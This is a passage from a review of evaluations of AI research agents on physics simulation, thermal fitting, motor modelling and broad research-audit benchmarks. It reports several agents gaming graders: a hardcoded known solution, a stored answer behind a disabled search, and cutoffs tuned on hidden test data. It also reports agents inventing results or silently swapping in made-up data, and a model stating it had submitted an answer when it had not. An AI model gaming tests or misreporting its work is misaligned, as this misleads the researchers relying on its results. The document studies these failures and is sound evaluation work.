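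The evidence that the five-step prompt helped Opus is also statistically weak. Three of the ten runs with the open and five-step prompts failed, and if the choice of prompt made no difference, all three failures would still occur under the same prompt one time in six.

Both Gemini models failed with the five-step prompt, and the rules they gave were opposites. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rule was that electron light always has the wider spread of arrival times. This held in its data at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons, but not at 20 or 25 metres. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was that muon light has the wider spread, and it proposed a cutoff for selecting muons at 10 metres. In its data at that distance, the spread was 4.27 nanoseconds for muons and 5.98 for electrons, so the cutoff would have favoured electrons. The Gemini models ran in a simpler program than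 Claude Code, so the difference from Opus may not come from the models alone, but their failures show that the prompt is not a reliable remedy.

The misleading prompt included the claim that electrons produce more early light, which all five Opus agents tested and rejected. One agent then recommended the overall spread of arrival times, arguing that the geometry of a long track spreads muon light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. By that explanation, the difference between muons and electrons should have been largest at 10 metres, but the agent's own table gave a spread there of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction as inconsistent, although muons had the higher early fraction at all three distances in its table.

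Eulig then pooled data from many runs and removed the latest 5% of photons from each event. The muon spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so a few late photons, not the track geometry, accounted for most of the spread. An agent may therefore reject a false claim on the evidence but still fail to test its own explanation against the same evidence.

Eulig presents these results as proof that the failure exists and does not estimate how common it is. The data could not support an estimate, because three failures in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%, and all the runs involve one task in one simulator. The models also have more capable successors, some of which appear in a later experiment on fitting physical properties. The conference abstract nevertheless says that "current coding agents" are reliable tools but unreliable scientific co-authors.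 The full paper limits this conclusion to the kind of simulation-based discovery it studied, and the evidence does not support a broader one.

### Two checks on an explanation

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, which tests the agent's explanation under a condition that the agent did not use to justify it. The checker turns the explanation into a prediction with a direction, such as "electrons have the wider spread at 20 metres", and looks up the result in the existing data or runs one more simulation. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the explanation before anyone accepts it. The check compares the explanation with simulated data instead of asking another language model to judge it, because a model might endorse a coherent but wrong argument.

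This check flags four of the seven coded failures, including all three Gemini cases. It misses the three agents that used the scaled window, which had limited their claims to short distances. For them Eulig uses a companion recomputation, which calculates the valid measure on the same data and compares it with the agent's explanation. The result from the 1-nanosecond window contradicts the claim that electrons have the sharper front. The recomputation requires knowing the valid measure in advance, so it suits replications of known results better than new discoveries.

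Together the checks flag all seven failures, but Eulig designed them after coding the runs and says that seven out of seven is not a prospective detection rate. The score is even less informative because the checks look for the same kind of contradiction between data and explanation that made a run count as a failure. Measuring a real detection rate would require new runs, coded by someone who has not seen the checks' results.

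A regime-shift check can also raise false alarms. On the misleading prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash said that muon light has the wider spread, although its own run at 25 metres showed the opposite. Eulig coded this as a failure because the agent called the measure robust despite the contrary result. But in the pooled data the muons do have the wider spread at 25 metres, so the contradiction came from random variation in a small simulation. The check needs enough simulated events to distinguish a wrong explanation from a chance result.

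A wrong mechanism can predict correctly in every tested condition, so passing a prediction check does not confirm the mechanism. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), agents had to infer laws of motion from simulated data in which the familiar law had been altered. In one simulated world, air resistance grew with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. All five agents proposed laws that predicted motion well enough to pass, even from new starting conditions, but only one recovered the altered exponent. Another agent's analysis pointed to an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported proportional resistance because that was simpler. The reported law's prediction errors were 2.3% and 8.4%, within the 10% limit.

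Some agents also found the right mechanism but predicted badly. In a world with altered gravity, four of five agents recovered the right exponent, but only one predicted the orbits accurately enough. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the coefficients may have built up over many orbits. Across the 20 runs with a readable answer, six predicted well with the wrong mechanism, and three had the right mechanism but predicted badly. These counts are provisional because Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs. They still show that a failed prediction is a reason to investigate a mechanism, but not always to discard it. *EurekaBench* (2026) assesses mechanisms separately and tells its reviewer to judge a proposed mechanism by what it does rather than by the names the agent gives its parts.

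No agent with the open prompt tested its explanation at a new distance in the way Eulig recommends, but some agent projects include comparable checks. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an analysis that at first used jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, to measure the particle activity around a muon. Validation showed that one list of jets included the muon itself and that the other came from a later stage than the selection under study, so the analysis stopped using jets for this purpose. There was no published answer to match, which shows that an agent project with the right validation can catch a misleading proxy without one.

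### Should evaluators judge only the outcome?

Checking explanations takes expert time, and good results on held-out data can be enough for people who use a method only under tested conditions. Eulig accepts this but replies that scientific claims usually extend to untested conditions. The scaled time window would pass a test on new events at 10 metres even though it encodes the wrong physics.

Another defence of judging outcomes is that an idea's origin doesn't matter if somebody can justify the idea independently. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, describes a neural network that found a pattern in the mathematics of knots. Nobody needed to understand the network's reasoning, because mathematicians turned the pattern into a theorem and proved it. By the same logic, an agent's wrong explanation of muon light would do little harm if physicists independently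 established when its measure works. Mo points out that fields without proofs need another way to justify results, and proposes automatic records of the agent's whole workflow.

Such records would have helped here, since the contradictions were in the agents' own data, but the record of one run cannot show whether the answer depended on the data. Zhang and Li (2026) prove this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, much as Moya and colleagues did for training records. In their experiment, Claude agents answered 95% of 18 biology questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the evidence and switched its answer when they reversed the evidence, the score was 41%.

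*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging outcomes cannot detect faulty reasoning. That goes too far, because the regime-shift check tests outcomes too, under a new condition. The disagreement is mostly about which outcomes to test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends judging AI systems by what they discover prospectively, and cites a contest that scores predicted protein structures against ones not yet released. Such tests can expose a wrong mechanism only if they include a condition where it gives a wrong prediction. A correct explanation helps people choose that condition. Someone who knows that the scaled window tracks the number of photons would test the window where muons and electrons produce the same number, and would see it fail.

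## An experiment on good fits with wrong physical properties

The agents in Eulig's experiment found a real difference between two particles but explained it wrongly. An agent that fits a simulator to data can fail more directly, by reporting a wrong value for the property it set out to measure. Weston and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built the benchmark SciResearch-Eval to test for this failure and reported the results in November 2026. The target quantities are a material's true thermal properties, and the proxy is how closely the simulator's temperatures match the measured ones.

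### Heating a sample with a flawed simulator

Each sample is a flat plate. A heater warms the front face, the rear face loses heat to the air, and thermometers record the temperatures. The agent starts with data from one experiment and may design four more by choosing the heater power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It also has a simulator of heat flowing through a plain one-piece plate. It has to fit the simulator to the data to estimate the material's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it), its heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and how fast the rear face loses heat to the air. For each property, it gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. It also has to predict a measurement it cannot make, at three times the permitted power and duration.

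The samples are simulated, so Weston and colleagues know their true properties exactly. They simulate the samples in finer detail than the agent's simulator does and add random thermometer noise to the output. In some samples the conductivity changes with temperature. Others have a glued joint that resists heat flow, radiate heat from the front face or lose heat through the sides. The agent's simulator includes none of these effects, and nobody tells the agent that they are missing.

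Other tasks have correct physics but can mislead the agent in a different way. The simulator's default grid may be too coarse, the data may be too weak to determine all three properties, or the agent may have to choose the right simulator from several options. About 30% of the tasks are controls with nothing wrong, where an agent that distrusts every simulator loses points.

Weston and colleagues froze the 93 test tasks before any model saw them. Nine models attempted each task three times, for 2,511 runs. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked real physics and the agent had no correct alternative. Before testing any model, Weston and colleagues tried scripted programs on separate practice tasks. A program that knew the truth outscored a careful one, which outscored one that simply fitted everything.

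### How the interval score works

The benchmark scores each range on a logarithmic scale. If $l$ and $u$ are the logarithms (base 10) of its two ends, the interval score is

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + 40 \times (\text{distance by which the range misses the truth}),$$

and lower is better. Suppose the true conductivity is 0.70. A range of 0.68 to 0.72 contains it and scores 0.025, which is just the range's width. A vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 also contains it but scores 0.60. A range of 1.15 to 1.25 has a width of only 0.036, but its lower end is 0.2156 above the truth on the logarithmic scale, so the score is 0.036 + 40 × 0.2156, or 8.66. A confident wrong answer therefore costs far more than a vague right one.

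Because of the factor of 40, an agent gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the range it believes has a 95% chance of containing the truth. Moving the upper end outwards by a small amount always adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 40 times that amount if the truth lies beyond that end. The move therefore lowers the expected score until the chance that the truth lies beyond the upper end falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves out 2.5% on each side.

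### Good predictions from wrong properties

On the controls, every model's ranges contained the true values at least 88% of the time, and the newer models also handled coarse grids and weak data well. The table shows the results at default settings when the simulator omitted real physics. The last two columns give the median error of the estimates and the median distance from the estimate to the end of the range.

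| Model | True property in range | Hidden measurement in range | Median error | Half-width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 100% | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 100% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 100% | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 100% | 19% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 78% | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38% | 96% | 18% | 3% |
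| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 67% | 20% | 1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 53% | 17% | 1% |

Seven of the nine models have nearly the same median error, probably because they mostly relied on fits to data the simulator could not explain. Such a fit gives about the same wrong value whichever model runs it. The widths of their ranges differ more, so Opus probably leads Gemma because it gave wider ranges, not because it measured better. The other two models, Fable and Astra, have errors about a hundredth as large, with ranges no wider than those of several of the seven.

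For each of the five newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the hidden measurement fell within the model's stated range every time. All five would have passed a test of prediction, although three of them often got the physical properties wrong. A model can also pass by stating a wide range, so a hit rate of 100% doesn't show that the predictions were precise.

The glued joint shows how a wrong property can give a right prediction. In a plate 10 millimetres thick with a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree, a heat flow of 1,000 watts per square metre produces a steady temperature difference of 10 degrees across the material itself. If the joint adds 1.4 degrees, a simulator without a joint can only reproduce the total of 11.4 degrees by lowering the conductivity to 0.88, which is 12% too low. At three times the power, the real and simulated differences are both 34.2 degrees. The fitted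 conductivity has absorbed the model discrepancy caused by the missing joint, so predicting the total correctly doesn't show that the conductivity is right.

In the benchmark the temperatures also change over time, so the match is less exact. On a practice task with a glued joint, the gap between the best fit and the data reached about 25 times the thermometer noise. The gap also followed a pattern, which was the agent's clue that the fit left out some physics.

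### A sample whose conductivity rises with temperature

In one practice task described by Weston and colleagues, the sample's conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature and rose as the sample warmed, but the simulator assumed that it was constant. Opus 5.5 ran only experiments that heated the sample strongly, and it reported a conductivity of 1.2 with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. That range is wide but still excludes the true value, so the answer scored 2.66. GPT-6 Astra added experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70 with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

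Gentle heating works because the simulator's assumption is almost true when the temperature barely changes. Suppose the conductivity rises by 0.01 for every degree of warming. If the experiment warms the sample by 50 degrees on average, the simulator returns about 1.20, and if it warms the sample by 20 degrees, about 0.90. Both values are for a hotter sample than the one the scientist asked about. Warming it by 1 degree gives 0.71, which is within 2% of the true value, even with the same flawed simulator. Thermometer noise matters more when the temperature rise is small, but averaging many readings reduces that noise, while it can't reduce the bias from too much heating.

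An agent with only hot experiments can still correct for the bias by extrapolating to zero warming. A straight line through the two results of 1.20 and 0.90 gives 0.70 there. Opus had made two fits of this kind, and a line through them gives 0.71, so it already had the data for a good answer when it reported 1.2.

Laboratories use the same correction on real materials. *A social system for production and utilization of thermophysical quantity data* (Baba and Akoshima, 2014) describes how Japan's national metrology institute measures thermal diffusivity, which is the conductivity divided by the heat capacity per unit volume. A laser pulse heats the front of a small disc, and the diffusivity is calculated from how quickly the rear warms up. Because the result can depend on the strength of the pulse, the institute repeats the measurement at different strengths, extends the line to zero temperature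 rise, and takes the value there as the material's intrinsic diffusivity. An expert would therefore recognise Astra's approach as ordinary good practice.

The answer of 1.2 may not be simply wrong, since a material whose conductivity changes with temperature has no single value. Weston and colleagues grade answers against the room-temperature value, but accept that an average over temperature would be defensible. In a later group of tasks, they asked explicitly for the sample's actual physical properties, with ranges that allow for flaws in the simulator. Opus's ranges still contained the true value in only 66% of cases, compared with 58% under the older wording. Heat loss through the sides doesn't have this ambiguity, and Opus's ranges contained its true value least often, in 35% of cases.

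### Why naming the missing physics was not enough

Opus named the missing effect in 35% of the runs that had one, compared with 66% for Astra and 89% for Fable. Opus 5.5 and Astra were also the judges. They read the written conclusions without knowing which model had written them. The two judges agreed in 98% of cases, but nobody checked their verdicts against human judgments.

A correct diagnosis helped Opus, but its ranges still missed the true value in 23% of the cases it diagnosed correctly. An agent can recognize that the sample contains a glued joint without knowing how much the joint resists heat flow, and the simulator has no setting for a joint. The fitted conductivity stays wrong until the agent finds data that the joint does not affect or estimates the joint's effect separately. Astra placed thermometers inside the plate to locate the unexpected temperature drop, then estimated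 the conductivity from the regions on either side of it.

Astra could also get the values right without the diagnosis. It named side loss in only one of 33 runs, but its ranges contained the true properties in 85% of them. It often ran short experiments, which give heat no time to reach the sides and escape. A grader who credited only the explanation would have failed nearly all of these runs and passed some of Opus's wrong values. Eulig's agents reached a result that held up, but their explanation did not, so an evaluation meant to test both has to check them separately.

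Running the right experiment was not enough either. Sonnet 5.5 tried gentle heating in 48 of its 114 runs with missing physics. In 37 of those, it based its final answer on a fit whose misfit was more than twice the noise, often because it had pooled the gentle-heating data with the rest, and only about half of its ranges were right. Astra based its answer on a single experiment in 96% of runs, usually one that the simulator fitted with a misfit of about 1.4 times the noise. Opus relied on a single experiment in 39% of runs, and its typical misfit was 21 times the noise.

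### What advice and extra reasoning changed

To test whether the weaker models hadn't thought of the right approach or couldn't carry it out, Weston and colleagues added a paragraph of advice to the prompt for the three Claude 5.5 models. One version explained that the fitting tool's ranges assume a perfect simulator and told the model to widen them. This changed the share of correct ranges by no more than one percentage point. Part of the reason may be that the advice suggested estimating the simulator's bias by comparing fits to different experiments. If every experiment heats the sample strongly, the fits share much of the same bias, so comparing them underestimates it.

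Another version stated Astra's strategy explicitly: find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits those data to within the noise, and use only those data. The models mostly followed it, and their interval scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The share of ranges that contained the true value rose by only 4 percentage points for Opus and 7 for Haiku, and did not rise for Sonnet. The estimates moved closer to the true values, but the models also narrowed their ranges. On samples that radiated heat, for example, Opus's typical error fell from 11% to 4%, yet fewer of its ranges contained the true value.

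The strategy helped most when it only required adjusting one setting. For samples whose conductivity changed with temperature, the share of correct ranges rose from 73% to 98% for Opus and from 81% to 98% for Sonnet. It hardly helped with joints, which resist heat however gently the heater warms the plate, and did not help with side loss, which requires short experiments. Weston and colleagues had written the strategy after looking at Astra's runs on the test tasks, so they repeated the comparison on newly generated tasks, with the analysis fixed in advance. The scores improved by similar amounts, and the share of correct ranges again barely changed.

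Longer reasoning had a much larger effect on some models. Most of these systems have a setting for how much they reason before acting, which affects how many tokens (word fragments) they write. The table compares the default with a high setting.

| Model | In range at default | In range at high setting | Thousands of tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% | 3.5 → 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% | 7.4 → 96 |
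| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% | 2.7 → 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 8.2 → 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% | 0.8 → 8.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% | 16 → 20 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the older and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Sonnet 4.5 and Muse wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much at the higher setting, so their results are weak evidence of how long reasoning would affect them. Qwen, an open-weight model, provides better evidence. It wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, nearly as many as Opus at its highest setting, but still got only 38% of its ranges right.

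Reasoning for longer did not make Opus behave like Astra. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus based its answer on one experiment in 99% of runs, but it tried gentle heating in only 18%. It recovered mainly by choosing better among the data it had and stating more realistic ranges. A new problem also appeared at that setting. In 33 of 198 runs, Opus reached the limit on how much text it could process and never submitted an answer, and in 16 of those it wrote that it had submitted one. With twice the limit, 22 of the 33 runs ended in a submission.

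### Do better models fix the problem?

These results count against Nguyen's suggestion that scaling alone would not obviously supply the missing judgement, and against reading the CLAX-PT project as evidence that capability matters little. All nine models worked without a supervisor, under essentially the same prompt, tools and limits. The share of correct ranges rose from 39% for Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, to 99% for Fable 5.2. For this kind of problem, choosing a newer model improved results more than any of the advice did.

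The experiment cannot show whether scale produced the improvement, because it compares finished products and cannot separate the effect of model size from that of training methods. The amount of reasoning also matters. Fable's share fell to 80% at its lowest reasoning setting, where it wrote slightly less than Astra does by default.

The task also differs from Nguyen's in the evidence available to the agent. Weston and colleagues chose missing effects that leave a misfit larger than the noise even in the best possible fit, so an agent that looked carefully at the misfit had evidence that something was wrong. The factor of 0.27 in the cosmology code removed that evidence by bringing every error under the tolerance. Responding well to a visible misfit therefore doesn't show that an agent would question a number once the misfit is gone.

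### Motors, magnets and open research problems

A study of other physical systems contains a wrong model with no visible misfit. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave 16 language models descriptions and measurements of devices and asked for working simulations built from standard components. One device was a battery that drives an electric motor. The current $i$ in the motor follows

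$$L\frac{di}{dt} = U - Ri - k_e\,\omega,$$

where $U$ is the battery voltage, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance and $\omega$ the motor's speed. The constant $k_e$ sets the voltage that the spinning motor generates, and another constant, $k_t$, sets the torque that it produces per unit of current. In this kind of motor they are the same physical quantity.

The smallest model in the study, with about 28 billion parameters, fitted the two constants separately and got 0.614 and 1.158. Its simulation matched the data to 1.03 times the noise on every experiment the agent had, including one withheld from the fit. It also passed five further experiments that no agent saw. But the simulated motor created energy, taking in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy over 20 seconds and delivering 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. No number of current and speed measurements could have revealed this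 error. If $U$, $R$, $L$ and $k_e$ all shrink by the same factor, both sides of the equation shrink together and the current stays the same. The torque depends only on $k_t$ and the current, so the speed stays the same too.

Stronger models did better in this experiment too. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all four simulated systems in every attempt, while seven of the 16 models never reduced their error to the noise level on any task they tried. Each model made only three to five attempts per task, and three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

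Most failures were visible in the agents' own numbers. Of the 48 runs that used permitted components but fitted badly, 42 already had too large a misfit on the data used for fitting. In two of these, the agent had left its fitted values out of the file it delivered. In 23 of the other 40, the agent reported a misfit or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway. Frochte and Schmidt then repeated some of the worst cases with an explicit limit on the acceptable misfit. Of these 24 runs, 13 succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. The explicit limit seems to have helped more than the general advice to widen ranges did in the heating experiment, though the tasks are different.

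*Into the Unknown* (2026), which had nine agents write papers on open research problems, also found large differences between models. Eleven of 15 papers by GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check, compared with six by GPT-5.6 Sol, four by Opus 5.5 and none by the other six agents. These counts make the differences look larger than they are, because a paper failed if it missed a single check. Astra passed 98% of individual checks and Opus 5.5 passed 90%.

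These results don't show how well the newest models would measure a real sample. SciResearch-Eval covers one area of physics and four kinds of missing effect, and a simple simulator is accurate for at least some experiments on its samples. A real sample may combine several effects, and instruments can also introduce errors. Baba and Akoshima report that when four national laboratories measured the same materials with the laser method, one laboratory's results differed systematically from the rest because its detector responded too slowly. An agent that looked for errors only in its simulator, and not in its thermometers, would miss this kind of error. Weston and colleagues also have no results from human scientists, so nobody knows whether 62% or even 94% is better than a typical researcher would achieve.

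Real devices rarely come with exact true values to grade a model against. Frochte and Schmidt included a real electromagnetic switch, and its builder reviewed several of the agents' models. Two models, one from Opus 5 and one from Kimi K3, reproduced the switch's behaviour about equally well. The parts of the Opus model corresponded to parts of the switch, and the builder judged that an engineer could adapt it to a new design. The Kimi model contained fitted lengths and areas that matched no dimension of the device, and the builder would have had to refit it for a new design.

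## Audits of many AI research runs

The experiments on muon light and heated plates each tested agents on one narrow kind of problem. Several other studies gave agents tasks from many fields and labelled what went wrong in each run. The failure rates they report vary widely, partly because the studies define failure differently.

### How AutoResearchEval labels a run

AutoResearchEval, a benchmark released in August 2026, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, each task describes what scientists already believed and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's findings. In 30 tasks, the agent works towards a score that a program can compute. The other 70 are open-ended, and the agent gets no feedback on its progress. Eight combinations of a language model and the software that runs it each attempted every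 task once, for a total of 800 runs.

To create the labels, experts read complete runs, wrote down the failures and grouped them into 45 categories. Three experts then labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds. Claude Opus 5 judged all 800 runs. It could open the agent's code, logs and data and rerun short calculations, because a report often doesn't reveal that the code did something different from what it describes. The judge listed the problems in each run with evidence for each one, and a second pass matched each problem to one category or to none.

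On the 50 runs, the judge found 81% of the failures that the experts had found, and the experts had also labelled 85% of the failures it reported. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 between the judge and the experts and 0.85 among the experts themselves. A model that saw only the transcript reached 0.53, so access to the files helped a lot.

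### How often proxies replaced the target

The judge found an average of 16 of the 45 failures in each run. The table shows the most relevant ones, with each one's lowest and highest rates among the eight systems.

| Failure | Share of all runs | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a serious flaw but did not fix it | 82.5% | 60–92% |
| Validation that could not fail | 69.0% | 64–74% |
| Substituted metric | 68.1% | 64–74% |
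| Success for the wrong reason | 43.8% | 26–53% |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3–36% |
| Fitting the grader or leaking test data | 10.1% | 2–17% |

A substituted metric is one that does not reflect the research question. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 measured how much the adoption of digital technology differs between small firms of different sizes, whereas the published study had measured prediction error. But the task does not tell the agent which measure the paper used, so some of the 68.1% may be agents that competently answered a different, reasonable question.

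Validation that could not fail is a clearer fault. One task asked the agent to learn the behaviour of a simulated system from noisy observations. The agent recognised the system and wrote its exact equations into the program, including a constant of 8. It also estimated the constant from the data and got 8.004, but the program used exactly 8 whenever the estimate was close. The estimate therefore had no influence on the forecast, although it looked like evidence of learning. The forecast error was zero, compared with 0.21 for the best published method.

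Eulig found that an agent had succeeded for the wrong reason when working with muon light. The agent simulated pulses from a formula plus noise and trained a classifier on them. It then fitted the same formula to each pulse before classifying it, which removed much of the noise and raised the accuracy from 40% to 68.8%. The published study had reported exactly the same gain, and the agent took the match as confirmation. However, the method worked because the agent already knew the formula behind its simulated data, and real pulses may not follow it.

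In another run, the agent produced something very close to a calibrated patch. It knew the decomposition temperature of a material containing each of four ions. It adjusted six parameters until its model matched all four temperatures to within about 0.1 degrees, then reported that it had discovered the mechanism. Six adjustable parameters can usually match four temperatures whether or not the mechanism is real. An automatic grader that compared the agent's conclusion with the published one still gave it 0.9 out of 1.

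The most common failure was to notice a serious flaw and deliver the work unchanged. One agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's energy demand 22.4% better than a neural network. In its own review, it called this finding "uninterpretable" because the network had barely learned anything, but it left the claim in the abstract. Unlike Nguyen's agent, which never checked where 0.27 came from, this agent identified the problem but didn't fix it. The instructions probably contributed, because they told agents to finish by adding a review that names the paper's weakest point, but not to revise the paper afterwards.

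### Two programs that returned a known answer

The judge found grader-fitting in 81 of the 800 runs. Grader-fitting covers tuning work to the benchmark's score, letting test data into the training, and reporting only the best results. It mostly applies to the 30 tasks with a computed score. If all 81 cases came from those tasks, their rate would be 34% (81 of 240 runs).

One of these tasks asked the agent to learn the solutions of differential equations from examples. For one equation, the documentation gave the exact solution, $\sin(\pi x)$. The agent's program returned $\sin(\pi x)$ for each test position $x$ without reading the training data, and its error was almost zero. The agent had also checked that the formula equals zero at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, as the problem required. For a second equation, the agent used the stated starting condition and a known solution method, again without the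 data.

The target was a program that can learn a solution when nobody has a formula for it. This program returns the correct solution to the task's equation, $\sin(\pi x)$, but it would return the same function if the equation changed. Testing more positions would not have exposed the problem, just as releasing more pendulums at 60° would not have exposed the factor of 1.073. The task was also partly at fault because its documentation gave away the answer.

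The other program was harder to recognise as a shortcut. The task concerned quantum error correction, which protects information by spreading it over many error-prone quantum bits. The agent had to search many variants of an error-correcting scheme for the one that leaves the fewest errors. Its program contained a working search, but the setting that enabled it was off by default and stayed off during grading, so the program returned an answer stored in its code.

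The agent explained this arrangement in a code comment, and it had probably found the stored answer by running the search in an earlier session. Saving the result of a long calculation is normal practice, so the answer may have been sound. But the graded program did no searching, so its score is not evidence that the search works. A reviewer who saw the search in the code could easily miss that it never ran.

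In a third run, the agent tuned its submission to the hidden test data rather than using a stored answer. It trained ordinary classifiers to detect attacks on computer networks, each with a cutoff for raising the alarm. The classifiers were legitimate, but the agent chose the cutoffs by submitting candidates to the scoring service and keeping those that scored best on the data meant for evaluating them. It called the service 128 times and ended with values such as 0.99992.

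### Four failures in two AI scientist systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) changed one condition at a time to find out what caused failures, which labelling finished runs does not show. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research idea into a written paper without human help. Both ran on models that are now well out of date.

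The systems had to develop a program that sorts strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that the answers could not be in any model's training data.

The first test was whether the systems choose easy datasets. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

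To test for leaked test data, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A legitimate run can then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit by one percentage point in one of its 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. Neither system had accessed the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

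Luo and colleagues tested for misleading metrics by offering the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They added errors that lowered one measure more than the other, so a system selecting metrics to flatter its results would have reported the higher one. The systems' choices were arbitrary instead. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two, and The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs.

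The fourth test found the strongest effect. Machine-learning researchers choose between candidate programs using validation data and keep the test data for a final check. If they choose by test score, the winner's score is partly luck. For example, if 20 programs are all truly 90% accurate, the best of them will score about 95.6% on average on a test set of 100 examples, but about 90.6% on a test set of 10,000. Choosing by test score therefore does less harm when the test set is larger.

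Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept the same choice. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking that candidate to picking it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. The selection step in both systems can see the test scores, so this can happen without any agent deciding to cheat. Developers can prevent it by withholding those scores.

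### Reproduction runs and physics projects

When an agent reproduces a published study, the paper specifies the method the agent should use. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning research with their system ABE-Ralph, which records a paper's methods and data requirements in advance and checks the agent's code and results against them. About 93% of the runs executed successfully, but only 13 of the 30 passed all the checks.

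The other 17 runs had 33 faults between them. Sixteen runs were incomplete, six silently changed the experimental setup and five replaced the central method with something trivial. In one of these five, the agent replaced a text generator that didn't work with an exact-match lookup, which reproduced the expected scores without any training. In four runs the experiment was so small that the published method lost its advantage, which made a correct claim look false. Two runs saved their results under the wrong labels. The failure rate is 57% counting every fault and 17% counting only replacement of the central method, the fault closest to gaming a proxy.

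*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) describes a benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. A run passes only if its numbers are right and it meets every requirement that the task's author considers essential. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, passed the numerical tests in 77 of 168 runs but passed overall in only 46. Gemini 4 Argon passed the numerical tests in 53 runs but passed overall in only 14. Some of the rejected runs had the right physics but left out a required comparison or relevant literature, so these gaps don't measure how often a correct answer came with a wrong mechanism.

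Physicists also read all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. They found a lack of rigour in 48% of the failed runs. Often, the agent's check relied on the same wrong assumption as its result, so it could not reveal the mistake. On a task about how polymers scatter radiation, agents kept an incorrect sign rule, tuned other parameters to compensate and claimed to have validated the model. They acknowledged the unresolved problem in an appendix to their papers.

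Another task involved measuring the same kind of ripple in the distribution of matter that CLAX-PT had to predict. The agents' programs failed a natural limiting-case check because they returned a precise length for the ripple even when the data contained none.

### Why cheating rates vary more than shortcut rates

All eight systems in AutoResearchEval had similar rates of substituting metrics and of using validation that could not fail. Rates of the failures closest to cheating varied far more. Grader-fitting ranged from 2% of runs for GPT-5 mini to 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and invented results from 3% for two Claude models to 36% for Qwen3.7 Max.

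A substituted metric or a circular validation is a weakness in the research design, and it counts as one even if the agent admits it. An agent that tests a theory on data simulated from the same theory has not broken any rule, and it may do so because the task supplied no data. Cheating is a narrower category, and models probably differ in how readily they cheat because of how their developers trained them.

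GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.7 Max had the two lowest rates of grader-fitting, but they also stopped early and failed to deliver usable files more often than the other agents. Their low rates may therefore reflect fewer opportunities to exploit a score rather than honesty.

The physicists who read the 168 GPT-6 Astra runs labeled none of them as reward hacking, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. But the model's most typical failures included circular checks, in which it validated its work with tests that the work could not fail.

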